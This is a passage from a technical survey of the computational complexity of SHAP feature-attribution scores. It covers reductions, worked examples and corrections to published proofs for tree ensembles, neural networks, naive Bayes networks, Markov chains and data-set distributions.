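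The hardness depends on large weights, as it does for the Shapley–Shubik index. If the weights are small whole numbers, a table of the possible weighted sums and their probabilities gives the average output. For example, 30 yes/no features with weights between $-10$ and 10, given to two decimal places, produce at most 60,001 different sums. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of dynamic programming to compute SHAP scores for linear classifiers, which return 1 if the weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the weights can have any number of digits, computing those scores is #P-hard too.

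*Additive Models Explained* extends the method to additive classifiers and recommends rounding a model's coefficients to make its scores tractable. The scores are then exact for the rounded model, which may classify some inputs differently from the original.

### Other models that contain logistic regression

A single neuron with a sigmoid activation is a logistic regression model, so Van den Broeck and colleagues' result also implies that computing SHAP scores is #P-hard for sigmoid neural networks. Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing the scores is also intractable, even under the uniform distribution, for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with 0.

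SHAP scores are easier to compute for some binarized neural networks, which use only $-1$ and 1 as weights and activations. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* shows that the computation takes polynomial time if the network's width, the number of neurons per layer, stays below a fixed bound. The problem remains hard if only the number of layers is bounded. Width matters because an algorithm that reads the features one at a time has to keep a running count, for each first-layer neuron, of how many inputs agree with its weights. The neuron's output depends only on this count. With $n$ features and $W$ neurons, there are at most $(n+1)^W$ combinations of counts, which is about 30,000 for 30 features and three neurons, but about $8\times10^{14}$ for ten neurons.

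Van den Broeck and colleagues also list naive Bayes classifiers among the models whose exact SHAP scores are hard to compute. These classifiers assume a naive Bayes distribution with the class as its root, so their formula for the probability of a class is a logistic regression. Here naive Bayes is the model being explained, and the features are still independent in the data distribution.

A weight of $w$ in the logistic regression corresponds to a ratio of $e^w$ between odds in the naive Bayes classifier, so a weight of a million would require a ratio with more than 400,000 digits. The reduction therefore works if the classifier's parameters are given as log-odds, but it does not run in polynomial time if they are given as ordinary fractions.

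### Averaging trees and letting them vote

Van den Broeck and colleagues list "random forests or additive tree ensembles" among the tractable models, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Huang and Marques-Silva object that this argument assumes a regression model. In Leo Breiman's original random forests, each tree votes for a class and the forest returns the class with the most votes. A majority vote is not a sum of the trees' outputs, so the argument does not apply.

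Computing SHAP scores is #P-hard for forests of decision trees that classify by majority vote. Given a CNF formula with $t$ clauses, we can build one small tree per clause that votes 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise, then add $t-1$ trees that always vote 0. If all the clauses are true, 1 wins by $t$ votes to $t-1$. If any clause is false, 0 wins. The forest returns 1 on exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula, so its average output gives the number of satisfying assignments.

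The lending rule has two clauses, "$X_0$" and "$X_1$ OR $X_2$", so its forest has three trees, one of which always votes 0. If we average the three votes instead of taking the majority, we get a different model, with different scores for the input $(1,1,1)$.

| Output of the forest | Value at $(1,1,1)$ | Average output | Income | Guarantor | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the votes | 2/3 | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
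| Majority vote | 1 | 3/8 | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The mean of the average vote depends only on how often each clause is true by itself. If every clause has three different variables and the features are fair, each clause is true with probability 7/8, so the mean is $\tfrac78\,t/(2t-1)$ whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The mean of the majority vote depends on how often all the clauses are true together, which is the hard part of counting satisfying assignments.

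Exact SHAP scores are also hard to compute for random forests with weighted votes, which Huang and Marques-Silva say scikit-learn uses, and for boosted-tree classifiers, because both can imitate a simple majority vote. Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that earlier claims of polynomial-time algorithms for random forests are wrong for the classifiers in common use. The claims remain correct when the output to be explained is a sum or an average over the trees.

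Using smaller trees does not make the scores tractable. Counting satisfying assignments is #P-hard even with two variables per clause, and a tree for such a clause has three leaves. Bassan, Amir and colleagues prove more generally that computing the scores remains #P-hard for voting ensembles of constant-size trees.

With independent features, computing exact SHAP scores for a voting ensemble of trees takes polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed. Suppose there are $k$ trees with at most $m$ leaves each. Choosing one leaf from each tree gives at most $m^k$ combinations, and for each one it is easy to compute the result of the vote and the probability that an input reaches all of those leaves. Five trees with eight leaves each have 32,768 combinations, but a hundred such trees have about $2\times10^{90}$. Bassan and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption, the exponent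 of $m$ must grow with the number of trees in any algorithm. They recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones if exact explanations are a priority.

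## What dependence between features does to the difficulty

When features are independent, the difficulty of computing SHAP scores depends on the model. Real features are rarely independent. For example, income helps predict postcode. When features are dependent, conditional SHAP scores can be hard to compute even for a model that just returns the value of one feature. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove this for feature distributions given by a naive Bayes network and for those taken directly from a data set. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that SHAP scores for decision trees can still be computed in polynomial time when the features follow a Markov chain.

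A model that returns $X_0$ is a useful test case because its SHAP scores are trivial to compute when the features are independent. For the input $(1,\dots,1)$, $X_0$ then scores $1-p_0$, where $p_0$ is the probability that $X_0=1$, and every other feature scores 0. When the features are dependent, the others also receive part of the credit because knowing their values helps predict $X_0$. How much each one helps depends on which others are already known.

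### Naive Bayes networks

In a naive Bayes network, the root $X_0$ could be an illness and the other features, $X_1,\dots,X_n$, its symptoms, linked to one another only through the illness. The probability of the illness given any one set of symptoms is easy to compute. But the score of $X_0$ averages over all $2^n$ sets, and Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that deciding whether it exceeds a threshold is NP-hard.

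Their proof starts from the partition problem, the yes/no version of the counting problem behind the logistic regression result: do some of the whole numbers $k_1,\dots,k_n$, whose total is $2c$, add up to exactly $c$? For a large number $m$, choose the probabilities in the network so that

$$\frac{\Pr(X_0=1)}{\Pr(X_0=0)}=e^{-m(c+1/2)},\qquad \frac{\Pr(X_i=1\mid X_0=1)}{\Pr(X_i=1\mid X_0=0)}=e^{mk_i}.$$

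Learning that symptom $i$ is present multiplies the odds of the illness by $e^{mk_i}$. If we know that all the symptoms in $S$ are present, and $s(S)$ is the sum of their numbers, the odds are $e^{m(s(S)-c-1/2)}$. Applying the function $\sigma$ from logistic regression to the logarithm of the odds gives the probability

$$v(S)=\sigma\big(m(s(S)-c-\tfrac12)\big).$$

The hardness proof for logistic regression uses the same expression, but in that proof a set of chosen numbers corresponds to an input of the model. Here it corresponds to a set of known features, so the hardness comes from the sum over subsets in the Shapley formula.

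Once $X_0$ is known, the expected output is 1. The score is therefore

$$\mathrm{SHAP}(X_0)=1-\sum_S a_{|S|}\,v(S),\qquad a_k=\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!},$$

where $S$ ranges over sets of symptoms and the weights add up to 1. As in the proof for logistic regression, we can pair each set with its complement, which here has the same weight. The two values of $v$ add up to nearly 0 if $S$ adds up to $c$, and to nearly 1 otherwise. It follows that

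$$\mathrm{SHAP}(X_0)\approx\frac12+\frac12\sum_{S:\,s(S)=c}a_{|S|}.$$

If the partition problem has no solution, the score is about $1/2$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest of the weights $a_k$. Solutions come in complementary pairs, so if a solution exists, the score is at least about $1/2+\varepsilon$. The threshold $\tfrac12(1+\varepsilon)$ lies halfway between these values. The approximation is good enough if $2\sigma(-m/2)\le\varepsilon$, which only requires $m$ to grow in proportion to $n$.

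With three numbers, the weights are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, so $\varepsilon=1/12$ and the threshold is $13/24\approx0.5417$. The next table gives the scores for two sets of numbers when $m=10$.

| Numbers | Half the total | Subsets with that sum | $\mathrm{SHAP}(X_0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 2 | both 1s, or just the 2 | 0.5833 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 3 | none | 0.5006 |

The result carries over to every family of distributions that includes naive Bayes networks, such as Bayesian networks of bounded treewidth and decomposable probabilistic circuits. It also applies to any class of models that contains one depending only on $X_0$, such as a linear regression with a single non-zero weight or a decision tree with a single test. Restricting the model to such a class therefore does not make the problem easier. The result also does not depend on the model returning the root. One can add a copy of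 $X_0$ as another leaf, hide the root and return the copy, which then has the score that $X_0$ had before.

Marzouk and de la Higuera describe the naive Bayes case as #P-hard. This is stronger than what the theorem states, but the same construction supports it. The numbers can be prepared in a standard way so that all solutions have the same size $h$. Each solution then adds about $a_h/2$ to the score, so a binary search over thresholds can be used to count the solutions. In the example with 1, 1 and 2, the score exceeds 1/2 by 1/12 and each solution adds 1/24, so there are two solutions.

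### A gap in the naive Bayes proof

The problem's definition requires rational network parameters, but powers of $e$ are irrational. Using powers of 2 and a slightly larger $m$ easily fixes this. The length of the numbers is a more serious problem, as it was for naive Bayes classifiers. The ratio $e^{mk_i}$ has about $1.44\,mk_i$ binary digits, while $k_i$ has only about $\log_2 k_i$, so writing out the ratios as ordinary fractions takes more than polynomial time.

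Restricting the proof to small numbers does not help, because a table of the reachable sums then solves the partition problem quickly.

D-SHAP takes polynomial time on the networks the proof constructs if their parameters are ordinary fractions. Suppose the ratios are powers of 2. Since $v(S)$ depends only on $s(S)$, we only need to count the subsets with each size and sum, which takes a table with $(n+1)(2c+1)$ entries. Writing out the ratios takes about $2mc$ digits, so the table is at most polynomially larger than the input. These networks therefore cannot show that the problem is NP-hard for ordinary fractions, unless P = NP.

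The proof does work for networks whose parameters are log-odds, because $mk_i$ takes few digits to write. It also works if the input can contain powers such as $2^{1000}$ in exponent notation. The 2022 journal version by Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues repeats the proof unchanged, and no correction seems to have appeared.

None of this refutes the theorem. A naive Bayes network can have short ratios such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, where every subset has a different product. A table of the possible products then has exponentially many entries, so the easy method is too slow. There may well be a proof that uses such networks.

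### Scores on a data set

On a data set, $v(S)$ is the model's average output over the rows that match the explained input on $S$. One pass through the rows computes $v(S)$ for any single $S$, yet F-SHAP is #P-hard, again even for models that return a single feature. The efficiency identity gives the sum of the scores, so the hard part is dividing this sum among the features. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove the hardness by linking the scores to a problem of counting satisfying assignments.

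Take a data set with three rows, a model that returns $X_0$, and the first row as the explained input.

| Row | $X_0$ | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only row 1 has $X_0=1$, so if $X_0$ is unknown, $v(S)$ is 1 divided by the number of rows that contain only 1s in the columns of $S$. There are three such rows for the empty set, two for $X_1$, one for $X_2$ and one for the pair. This gives

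$$\mathrm{SHAP}(X_0)=1-\left(\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac16\left(\tfrac12+1\right)+\tfrac13\cdot1\right)=\tfrac{11}{36}.$$

$X_2$ has the same column as $X_0$ and gets the same score, and $X_1$ gets 1/18. The sum is 2/3, as it should be.

To see why such scores are hard to compute in general, consider the part of the table formed by rows 2 and 3 and the columns $X_1$ and $X_2$. Give these rows the logical variables $U_1$ and $U_2$, and the columns $V_1$ and $V_2$. For every 0 in this small matrix, write a clause that joins the variables of its row and its column:

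$$(U_1\lor V_1)\land(U_1\lor V_2)\land(U_2\lor V_2).$$

Suppose $V_j$ is false for the columns in some set $S$ and true for the others. Then $U_i$ must be true for each row with a 0 somewhere in $S$, but can be true or false for each row with only 1s in $S$. If there are $\ell(S)$ rows of the second kind, there are $2^{\ell(S)}$ ways to complete the assignment. The formula therefore has $\sum_S2^{\ell(S)}=4+2+1+1=8$ satisfying assignments.

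The score of $X_0$ depends on the same numbers $\ell(S)$, but it averages $1/(\ell(S)+1)$ instead of summing $2^{\ell(S)}$. The 1 in the denominator counts row 1, which matches every set. If we can compute from the scores how many sets have each value of $\ell$, we can also compute the number of satisfying assignments. Any formula without negations whose clauses each join a $U$ to a $V$ corresponds to a matrix in this way. Provan and Ball showed in 1983 that counting the satisfying assignments of such formulas is #P-hard.

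### From the scores to the number of assignments

Suppose the matrix has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and let $a_{\ell k}$ be the number of sets of $k$ columns for which exactly $\ell$ rows contain only 1s in those columns. The reduction recovers these numbers by computing scores on several enlarged data sets.

We first need the sums over sets of each size,

$$v_k=\sum_{|S|=k}\frac{1}{\ell(S)+1},$$

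which are 1/3, 3/2 and 1 in the example. A single score gives only one equation for the three unknowns. We can get more equations by adding $z$ copies of the column $X_0$ to the data. If any copy is known, it already identifies row 1, and learning $X_0$ then changes nothing. The contributions of the remaining sets stay the same, but their weights change:

$$\mathrm{SHAP}(X_0)=\frac{1}{z+1}-\sum_{k=0}^{n}\frac{k!\,(n+z-k)!}{(n+z+1)!}\,v_k.$$

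The term $1/(z+1)$ is the probability that $X_0$ comes before all its copies in a random order. The scores for $z=0$, 1 and 2 are 11/36, 5/24 and 19/120. The three equations have the unique solution $v_0=1/3$, $v_1=3/2$ and $v_2=1$.

Next, we separate the sets by $\ell$. We add rows with $X_0=0$ and 1s in all the columns of the matrix, so that, together with row 1, $\Gamma$ rows match every set. The sum for size $k$ becomes $\sum_\ell a_{\ell k}/(\ell+\Gamma)$. For sets with one column, $\Gamma=1$, 2 and 3 give

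$$a_{01}+\tfrac12a_{11}+\tfrac13a_{21}=\tfrac32,$$
$$\tfrac12a_{01}+\tfrac13a_{11}+\tfrac14a_{21}=\tfrac56,$$
$$\tfrac13a_{01}+\tfrac14a_{11}+\tfrac15a_{21}=\tfrac7{12}.$$

The solution is $a_{01}=a_{11}=1$ and $a_{21}=0$. One of the two columns has no matching row in the matrix, and the other has one.

In general, $n+1$ values of $z$ and $m+1$ values of $\Gamma$ are enough. The reduction therefore uses $(m+1)(n+1)$ scores, on data sets with at most $2m+1$ rows and $2n+1$ columns.

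The published proof adds columns that contain only 0s or only 1s instead of copies of $X_0$. When a column of 0s is known to equal 1, no row matches, and $v$ is 0 by convention. The last step of the proof assumes that $v(S\cup\{X_0\})$ is 1 for every $S$, which is false in this case. Using copies of $X_0$ repairs the step. The explained input is then always a row of the data, so the hardness does not depend on the convention.

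### From formulas back to scores

Van den Broeck and colleagues also prove the converse, that an oracle for the average value of these formulas can be used to compute the scores of any polynomial-time model on a data set. Because scores are linear in the model, they only need to consider models that return 1 on a single row $r$ and 0 on all the others. For such a model, $v(S)$ is 0 if $r$ differs from the explained input on $S$, and otherwise 1 divided by the number of rows that match the input on $S$. The scores therefore depend only on how many sets of each size match each number of rows.

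To find these counts, let each $U_i$ be true with probability $p$ and each $V_j$ with probability $q$, all independently. The probability that the formula is true is

$$\sum_{\ell,k}a_{\ell k}\,p^{\,m-\ell}\,q^{\,n-k}(1-q)^k.$$

Different values of $p$ and $q$ give a system of linear equations that determines every $a_{\ell k}$. Setting the probability of a variable to 1 removes its row or column from the matrix, so queries about one formula are enough for the whole calculation. They also cover the sets that contain $X_0$, for which one removes the rows with $X_0=0$.

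Computing scores on data sets and averaging these formulas are therefore equally hard under Cook reductions. This is surprising because the features in a data set can depend on one another in any way, while the formulas' variables are independent.

The difficulty comes from the number of features, not the number of rows. With few features, brute force is feasible because it needs one pass through the data for each set of known features.

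### Data sets as mixtures

A mixture model first draws a hidden class at random and then draws each feature independently, with probabilities that depend on the class. Any data set with $m$ rows is a mixture of $m$ equally likely classes, each of which fixes the features at the values in one row. Computing conditional scores is #P-hard for data sets, so it is also #P-hard for mixtures, even if every parameter is 0, 1 or $1/m$. It remains #P-hard if the 0s and 1s are replaced with probabilities extremely close to them, because the scores on a data set are fractions with denominators of known length and can be recovered by rounding.

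Hidden Markov models have the same problem, because the hidden state, which changes from one feature to the next, can store which row was drawn. Marzouk and colleagues list conditional scores as #P-hard under these models for decision trees, linear regression and weighted automata, whereas interventional scores take polynomial time in the same cases. For data sets, they list conditional scores only as NP-hard, which is weaker than the #P-hardness theorem.

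The mixture also fills part of the gap in the naive Bayes proof. Suppose the class is a visible feature, and the model returns 1 when the class is that of row 1. When the class is unknown, $v(S)$ is again 1 divided by the number of matching rows, and the reduction works as before. F-SHAP and D-SHAP are therefore #P-hard for naive Bayes networks whose probabilities are short, ordinary fractions, provided the root can take as many values as there are rows. This argument does not cover networks with a two-valued root.

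### Markov chains

In a Markov chain, each feature depends directly only on the one before it. One example is a customer's account status month by month, if next month's status depends only on this month's. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that conditional scores take polynomial time under such distributions for three classes of models:

- Decision trees with yes/no outputs.
- Disjoint DNFs, which are ORs of ANDs in which no two ANDs can be true at once. A decision tree is easy to convert into one, with an AND for each leaf that returns 1.
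- Weighted automata, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, multiply the matrices that belong to the symbols, and turn the result into a number.

The theorem assumes that all the probabilities in the chain are positive. By linearity, it also covers sums and averages of decision trees.

Suppose three binary features $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ form a chain. $X_1$ is 1 with probability 1/2, and each of the others equals its predecessor with probability 3/4. The model returns $X_1$, and the input to explain is $(1,1,1)$. If only $X_2$ is known, the expected output is 3/4, and if only $X_3$ is known, it is 5/8. If both are known, it is still 3/4, because $X_3$ is linked to $X_1$ only through $X_2$. The SHAP scores of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 17/48, 5/48 and 1/24.

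In a longer chain, if the model returns $X_j$ and $X_j$ is unknown, the expected output depends only on the nearest known feature on each side. With 100 features, there are at most 2,550 combinations of nearest neighbours, including cases where a side has no known feature. For each combination, a binomial coefficient gives the number of sets of each size. We can therefore add up the contributions without listing the $2^{99}$ sets.

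### Why a chain is easier than a star

A naive Bayes network is a star with the root in the centre. The difference in difficulty between stars and chains comes from how the probability of the known values factorizes, because every conditional expectation divides by this probability. Treewidth does not explain the difference, since both graphs are trees.

In a chain, if the known features are at positions $i_1<i_2<\dots<i_r$, then

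$$\Pr(X_S=x_S)=\Pr(x_{i_1})\,\Pr(x_{i_2}\mid x_{i_1})\cdots\Pr(x_{i_r}\mid x_{i_{r-1}}).$$

Each factor involves only two consecutive known features, so an algorithm can divide by the product one factor at a time as it moves along the chain.

In a star with an unknown root, the corresponding probability is a sum of two products,

$$\Pr(X_S=1)=p_0\prod_{i\in S}\alpha_i+(1-p_0)\prod_{i\in S}\beta_i,$$

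where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the probabilities that $X_i=1$ when $X_0$ is 1 and 0, respectively. The reciprocal of a sum does not split into factors. An algorithm that goes through the features one by one would have to keep track of the ratio between the two products, which can take exponentially many values. In the NP-hardness proof, the logarithm of this ratio encodes the subset sum.

Marzouk and de la Higuera use this property of chains in their algorithm. They write a set of known features as a pattern such as 1#0#, in which # marks an unknown value. A weighted automaton reads the pattern from left to right and computes the reciprocal of the pattern's probability. It stores only the current position, the position of the last known feature and the value of that feature. For 30 yes/no features, this takes $31\cdot31\cdot3=2{,}883$ states, where the factor 3 covers the two possible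 values and the case in which no feature is known yet. Combining this automaton with others for the chain, the model and the sets of a given size turns the sum over all sets into a product of matrices of polynomial size.

### Extending the chain result

Computing conditional SHAP scores is #P-hard even for chains in which each feature depends on just two predecessors. Marzouk and de la Higuera suggest that their method extends easily from chains with one predecessor per feature to chains with a few, but for conditional scores this cannot be true in general if, as is usually assumed, #P-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms.

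To see this, take a mixture with one class per row. The features at odd positions all repeat the class, and those at even positions contain the entries of the chosen row. Each odd feature after the first copies the one two places earlier, and each even feature depends only on the one just before it. The model returns 1 if the first feature is the class of row 1. The later copies of the class replace the extra copies of $X_0$ in the reduction for data sets, and longer sequences provide more of them. The automaton fails on such a chain because later features can still depend on earlier ones when the last known feature is given. If only even positions are known, the unknown odd features still transmit the class to later positions.

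The paper also names deterministic and decomposable circuits as a natural class to study next. Computing their SHAP scores takes polynomial time when features are independent but is #P-hard when the features follow a Markov chain. The hardness reduction starts from any formula that is an AND of ORs and gives each occurrence of a variable its own feature. Features for the same variable sit next to each other, and the chain copies the first value to the rest. For example, $(Y_1\lor Y_2)\land(Y_2\lor Y_3)$ needs four features, and the middle two are always equal because both stand for $Y_2$.

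The formula is now easy to write as a circuit with only AND and NOT gates. The circuit is decomposable because each feature appears once, and deterministic because it has no OR gates. Under the chain, its average output is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the original formula, which is 5/8 in the example. If all four features were independent, the average would be 9/16. The efficiency identity gives this average from the scores, so computing the scores is at least as hard as counting satisfying assignments. The problem remains hard for these circuits even if all probabilities must be positive, because copying with a probability just below 1 changes the average too little to affect the count after rounding. Decision trees avoid this difficulty because the probability of reaching each leaf is a product of factors along the chain.

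## Interventional and baseline scores

On a data set, conditional scores are #P-hard to compute even for a model that just returns the feature $X_0$. This model's interventional scores are trivial, since under any data distribution $X_0$ scores $x_0-\mathbf{E}[X_0]$ and every other feature scores 0. Conditional SHAP divides by the probability of the known values, which changes with every subset. Interventional and baseline SHAP don't condition on the known values, so they avoid this division.

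Marzouk and colleagues examine how much this matters by varying the version of the score, the type of model and the data distribution. They consider both the scores for one input and their average over many inputs. The next table gives the results for one input.

| Version and distribution | Decision trees, regression tree ensembles, linear regression, weighted automata | Tree ensembles that vote, sigmoid networks, recurrent ReLU networks |
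|---|---|---|
| Baseline | polynomial | hard |
| Interventional, independent features | polynomial | hard |
| Interventional, data set | polynomial | hard |
| Interventional, hidden Markov model | polynomial | hard |
| Conditional, independent features | polynomial | hard |
| Conditional, data set | hard | hard |
| Conditional, hidden Markov model | hard | hard |

"Hard" means that a polynomial-time algorithm would imply P = NP. Marzouk and colleagues list some of these cases only as NP-hard or coNP-hard, but all of them are #P-hard.

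### Interventional scores as averages of baseline scores

On a data set with rows $r^1,\dots,r^m$, the interventional value function is

$$v(S)=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m F(x_S;\,r^k_{\bar S}).$$

Each term is the value function of baseline SHAP with one row as the reference input. Shapley values are linear in the value function, so an interventional score is the average of $m$ baseline scores. For other distributions, it is the expected baseline score when the reference input is drawn from the distribution.

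The lending rule $X_0$ AND ($X_1$ OR $X_2$) with fair, independent features has eight equally likely reference inputs. These are the baseline scores for the approved applicant $(1,1,1)$:

| Reference input | Income | Guarantor | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| (0,1,0), (0,0,1) or (0,1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1,1,0), (1,0,1) or (1,1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
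| **Average over all eight** | **11/24** | **1/12** | **1/12** |

The averages are the familiar scores.

A baseline score is an interventional score for a distribution that always produces the same input $r$. The features are independent because none of them varies, so the equivalence between scores and average outputs applies. Baseline scores therefore take polynomial time for every class of models whose expectation problem does. An interventional score on a data set also takes polynomial time for these classes, since it is the average of the baseline scores obtained by using each row as $r$. This adds deterministic and decomposable circuits, factorization machines and formulas of bounded treewidth to the models in the table's middle column.

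Standke and colleagues find a similar link for rankings. In their setting, dropping a column from a table has the same effect as setting its weight to 0, so the column's Shapley value is a kind of baseline score. They show that computing this value is exactly as hard as computing the SHAP score of the column's weight.

For decision trees there is a direct formula. Take a leaf with value $c$. Let $a$ be the number of features on its path for which the explained input passes the tree's test and the reference input fails, and let $b$ be the number for which it is the other way round. If both inputs fail some test, the leaf contributes nothing. Otherwise, a mixture of the two inputs reaches the leaf exactly when all $a$ features are known and all $b$ features are unknown. In a random order, one of the $a$ features completes this condition if it comes last among the $a$ and before all the $b$,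 and one of the $b$ features destroys it if it comes first among the $b$ and after all the $a$. Their scores from this leaf are therefore

$$c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\qquad\text{and}\qquad -c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}.$$

The tree for the lending rule has two approving leaves. With the reference input $(0,0,0)$, the leaf for applicants with an income and a guarantor gives each of these features 1/2. The leaf for applicants with an income and collateral but no guarantor has $a=2$ and $b=1$, so it gives income and collateral 1/6 each and the guarantor $-1/3$. The totals are 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for the guarantor and collateral, as in the table.

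For an ensemble of 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a data set of 1,000 rows, there are 3.2 million such leaf calculations, which a computer can do easily.

Averaging also works for mixtures of a few hidden classes. For a naive Bayes network with a two-valued root, one computes the scores once for each value of the root, with independent features, and averages the results, weighted by the probabilities of those values.

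### Hidden Markov models and weighted automata

A hidden Markov model draws each feature from a distribution that depends on a hidden state, and the state changes at random from one feature to the next. The model is also a mixture, with one class for each path through the hidden states. With 30 features and five states, there are about $9\times10^{20}$ paths, too many to average over one at a time.

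Marzouk and colleagues get around this with weighted automata. As in the work on Markov chains, they write a set of known features as a pattern such as 0#1#. If $p$ ranges over the patterns in which feature $i$ is unknown, the score is

$$\mathrm{SHAP}(i)=\sum_p w(p)\sum_z \Pr(z)\,\big(F(x,z,p^{+i})-F(x,z,p)\big).$$

Here $w(p)$ is the Shapley weight, $p^{+i}$ is the pattern with feature $i$ filled in, and $F(x,z,p)$ is the model's output on the input that takes its known features from $x$ and the rest from $z$.

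Both sums have exponentially many terms, but small automata can compute all the factors while reading the features from left to right:

- One automaton reads $p$, counts the unknown features and returns the weight.
- The hidden Markov model reads $z$ and returns its probability.
- A third automaton reads the mixed input together with $p$ and $z$, and checks that each feature comes from the right place.
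- The model, as an automaton, reads the mixed input and returns the output.

Running the automata side by side gives one larger automaton, whose states are combinations of theirs and whose matrices are Kronecker products of theirs. The sum over all strings then turns into a product of sums:

$$\sum_{s_1,\dots,s_n} M(s_1)\,M(s_2)\cdots M(s_n)=\Big(\sum_s M(s)\Big)^n.$$

If the matrices differ from position to position, the right-hand side is a product of $n$ different sums.

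The calculation amounts to moving through the features while keeping a table of running totals, one for each combination of the number of features known so far, the hidden state and the model's state. With 30 features, five hidden states and a ten-state model, about 1,500 totals are enough. Marzouk and colleagues use a larger weight automaton, with on the order of $n^3$ states, and say there is room for improvement.

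A decision tree becomes an automaton with roughly one state per leaf, which discards a leaf as soon as the input fails one of its tests. For a sum of trees, one places their automata side by side. Linear regression can use the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&w\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $w$ is the contribution of the current feature, because multiplying such matrices adds their top-right entries. The automaton in the paper's appendix multiplies the weights instead of adding them, but this change repairs it. Linear regression does not really need an automaton, though. Its interventional scores are $w_i(x_i-\mathbf{E}[X_i])$ for any distribution, so only the average of each feature matters.

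The method does not extend to conditional scores because the reciprocal of the probability of the known values does not split into factors. The same is true for naive Bayes networks.

### Tree ensembles that vote

Even baseline scores are hard to compute for a tree ensemble that classifies by majority vote. Marzouk and colleagues prove this with a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether an AND of three-variable clauses can be satisfied.

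For a formula $\Psi$ with $m$ clauses and $n$ variables, the construction uses the same kind of forest as the counting proof for independent features, with one tree per clause and $m-1$ null trees that always vote 0. It adds only a feature $X_{n+1}$, which must be 1 for any clause tree to vote 1. The ensemble therefore returns 1 exactly when $\Psi$ is true and $X_{n+1}=1$.

The explained input is all ones and the reference input is all zeros. A set $S$ of known features then stands for the assignment that makes the variables in $S$ true and the others false. Learning $X_{n+1}$ changes the output from 0 to 1 if this assignment satisfies $\Psi$, and changes nothing otherwise. The score of $X_{n+1}$ is therefore

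$$\sum_{S\text{ satisfies }\Psi}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|)!}{(n+1)!},$$

which is greater than 0 exactly when $\Psi$ is satisfiable. One D-SHAP question with threshold 0 answers the satisfiability question, so the decision problem is NP-hard under many-one reductions.

The formula $X_1$ OR $X_2$ shows how this works, although it is too short for 3-SAT. It has one clause, so the ensemble has one clause tree and no null trees. In a random order, the added feature $X_3$ changes the output unless it comes before both $X_1$ and $X_2$, so its score is 2/3. If we add the clause "NOT $X_1$ OR NOT $X_2$", the ensemble has two clause trees and one null tree. Now only assignments with exactly one true variable satisfy the formula, so the score falls to 1/3.

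With one more step, the same construction counts satisfying assignments. Add $z$ new variables to $\Psi$ and require each of them to be false. This leaves the satisfying sets as they were but changes their weights, since there are now $z$ more features. Let $a_k$ be the number of satisfying sets of size $k$. The score of the added feature becomes

$$\sum_{k=0}^n a_k\,\frac{k!\,(n+z-k)!}{(n+z+1)!}.$$

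For $X_1$ OR $X_2$, the scores for $z=0$, 1 and 2 are 2/3, 1/4 and 2/15. The resulting equations have the unique solution $a_0=0$, $a_1=2$ and $a_2=1$, so there are three satisfying assignments. In general, $n+1$ scores are enough to recover the number of satisfying assignments, so computing baseline scores for voting ensembles is #P-hard. Computing interventional scores on data sets is also #P-hard, since a data set can consist of one row.

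Interventional SHAP scores can be harder to compute than conditional ones. Consider a data set that contains only the all-ones input $x$ and the all-zeros input $r$. Any one feature's value determines the whole row, so conditional SHAP gives each of the $n$ features of a model $F$ the score $(F(x)-F(r))/(2n)$. Computing this takes two runs of the model, however complicated it is. Interventional SHAP also runs the model on mixtures of the two rows, which do not occur in the data. For the voting ensemble above, the added feature's interventional score is half its baseline score, and deciding whether it is positive is NP-hard.

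### Voting games and neural networks

For neural networks, Marzouk and colleagues start from the problem of deciding whether a player in a weighted voting game is a dummy, meaning that the player never changes whether a coalition wins. This problem is coNP-complete. If the weights are 2, 2 and 1 and the quota is 4, the player with weight 1 is a dummy, because a coalition wins exactly when it contains both of the other players.

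The reduction turns each player into a yes/no feature. The explained input is again all ones and the reference input is all zeros, so the known features correspond to the members of the coalition.

A recurrent ReLU network that reads one feature at a time can reproduce the game exactly. At each step, each neuron takes the previous neuron's value and adds its own player's weight if the current feature is 1. After the last feature, the last neuron holds the coalition's total weight, and the network returns 1 if this reaches the quota. A dummy's baseline score is 0. Any other player's score is positive, because adding a player never makes a winning coalition lose. A threshold of 0 therefore separates dummies from other players.

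Deciding whether the score is greater than 0 is therefore NP-hard, and deciding whether it equals 0 is coNP-hard. One line in the paper's appendix swaps these two results. Because the network reproduces the game exactly, stronger results carry over from the Shapley–Shubik index, so computing the baseline scores is #P-hard and comparing them with an arbitrary threshold is PP-complete.

A sigmoid network returns

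$$\sigma\Big(k\big(\textstyle\sum_j n_jx_j-q+\tfrac12\big)\Big),$$

where $n_j$ is the weight of player $j$, $q$ is the quota and $k$ sets the steepness of the curve. The curve is never quite flat, so even a dummy with positive weight raises the output a little and gets a positive score. The threshold has to lie above the largest score a dummy can get and below the smallest score any other player can get.

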